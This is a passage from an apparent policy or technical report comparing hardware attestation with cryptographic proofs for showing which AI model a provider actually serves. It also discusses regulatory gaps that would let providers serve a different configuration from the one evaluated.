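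Google already runs a service of this kind, called Private AI Compute. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google said in November 2025 that protected AMD processors handle incoming requests and a protected platform built on its own TPU chips runs the model. A machine gets its credentials only if its measurements match Google's internal reference values. This protects the service from altered machines, but an outside auditor would need to see the reference values and know which software they correspond to. Google also designs the TPUs, so for that part of the system the auditor would be trusting the company it is auditing.

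Anthropic published a less developed design with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. In this design, a security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. According to noze, Anthropic called the design a sketch of early research. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says the joint work is meant to protect model weights and users' data. An auditor could use the same measurements to identify which model is running, but only if the developer lets the auditor check them.

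Attestation takes far less computation than a proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite attested systems that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as unprotected inference, while the integer proofs take 41 to 95 times as long. The attestation figures come from small image classifiers on older Intel processors with at most 256 megabytes of protected memory. Moving data in and out of that memory caused part of the slowdown, so the figures are a poor guide to how much attestation would slow a language model on modern chips.

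The main objection to attestation is the trust it requires. Song says it depends on the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and on secrets not leaking through timing or power use. A single flaw could let a provider fake the measurements on every machine of that type. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that these systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because the provider keeps the machines in its own building. The same report says current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Song also objects that attestation ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to TPUs, though Google's system shows that a TPU version is possible, at least for the company that makes the chip.

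A provider could combine the two methods, using attestation for every reply and proofs for a random few. To cheat, it would then have to break the hardware and avoid the random checks. But both methods must cover the same model. If the provider proves an integer model and attests a floating-point one, the attestation will correctly show that the server is running something other than the proven model.

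### Rules on the served configuration

A rule can require an evaluation without requiring that it cover the exact configuration in service. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the EU AI Act as requiring evidence on transparency, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems. A provider could gather this evidence on a full-precision model and then serve a compressed one, unless the regulator asks which version users receive. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while serving a different configuration from the one tested.

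In August 2026, Ferrara was still proposing that regulators require evaluations to name the deployed configuration, which suggests that the rules Ferrara had in mind did not clearly require it. Ferrara calls this a small request that is easy to meet. Naming the configuration would help, but the name can be misleading. In the builds Ferrara examined, the stated precision understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

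A regulator could ask for a commitment to the model's weights instead of a label such as "4-bit". The evaluator would record it in its report, and the provider would have to show that the model it serves matches the commitment. Two models with the same label can behave quite differently, but they can't share a commitment unless their weights are identical. The regulator would also have to specify the system prompt, sampling rule and other settings, since the commitment doesn't cover them.
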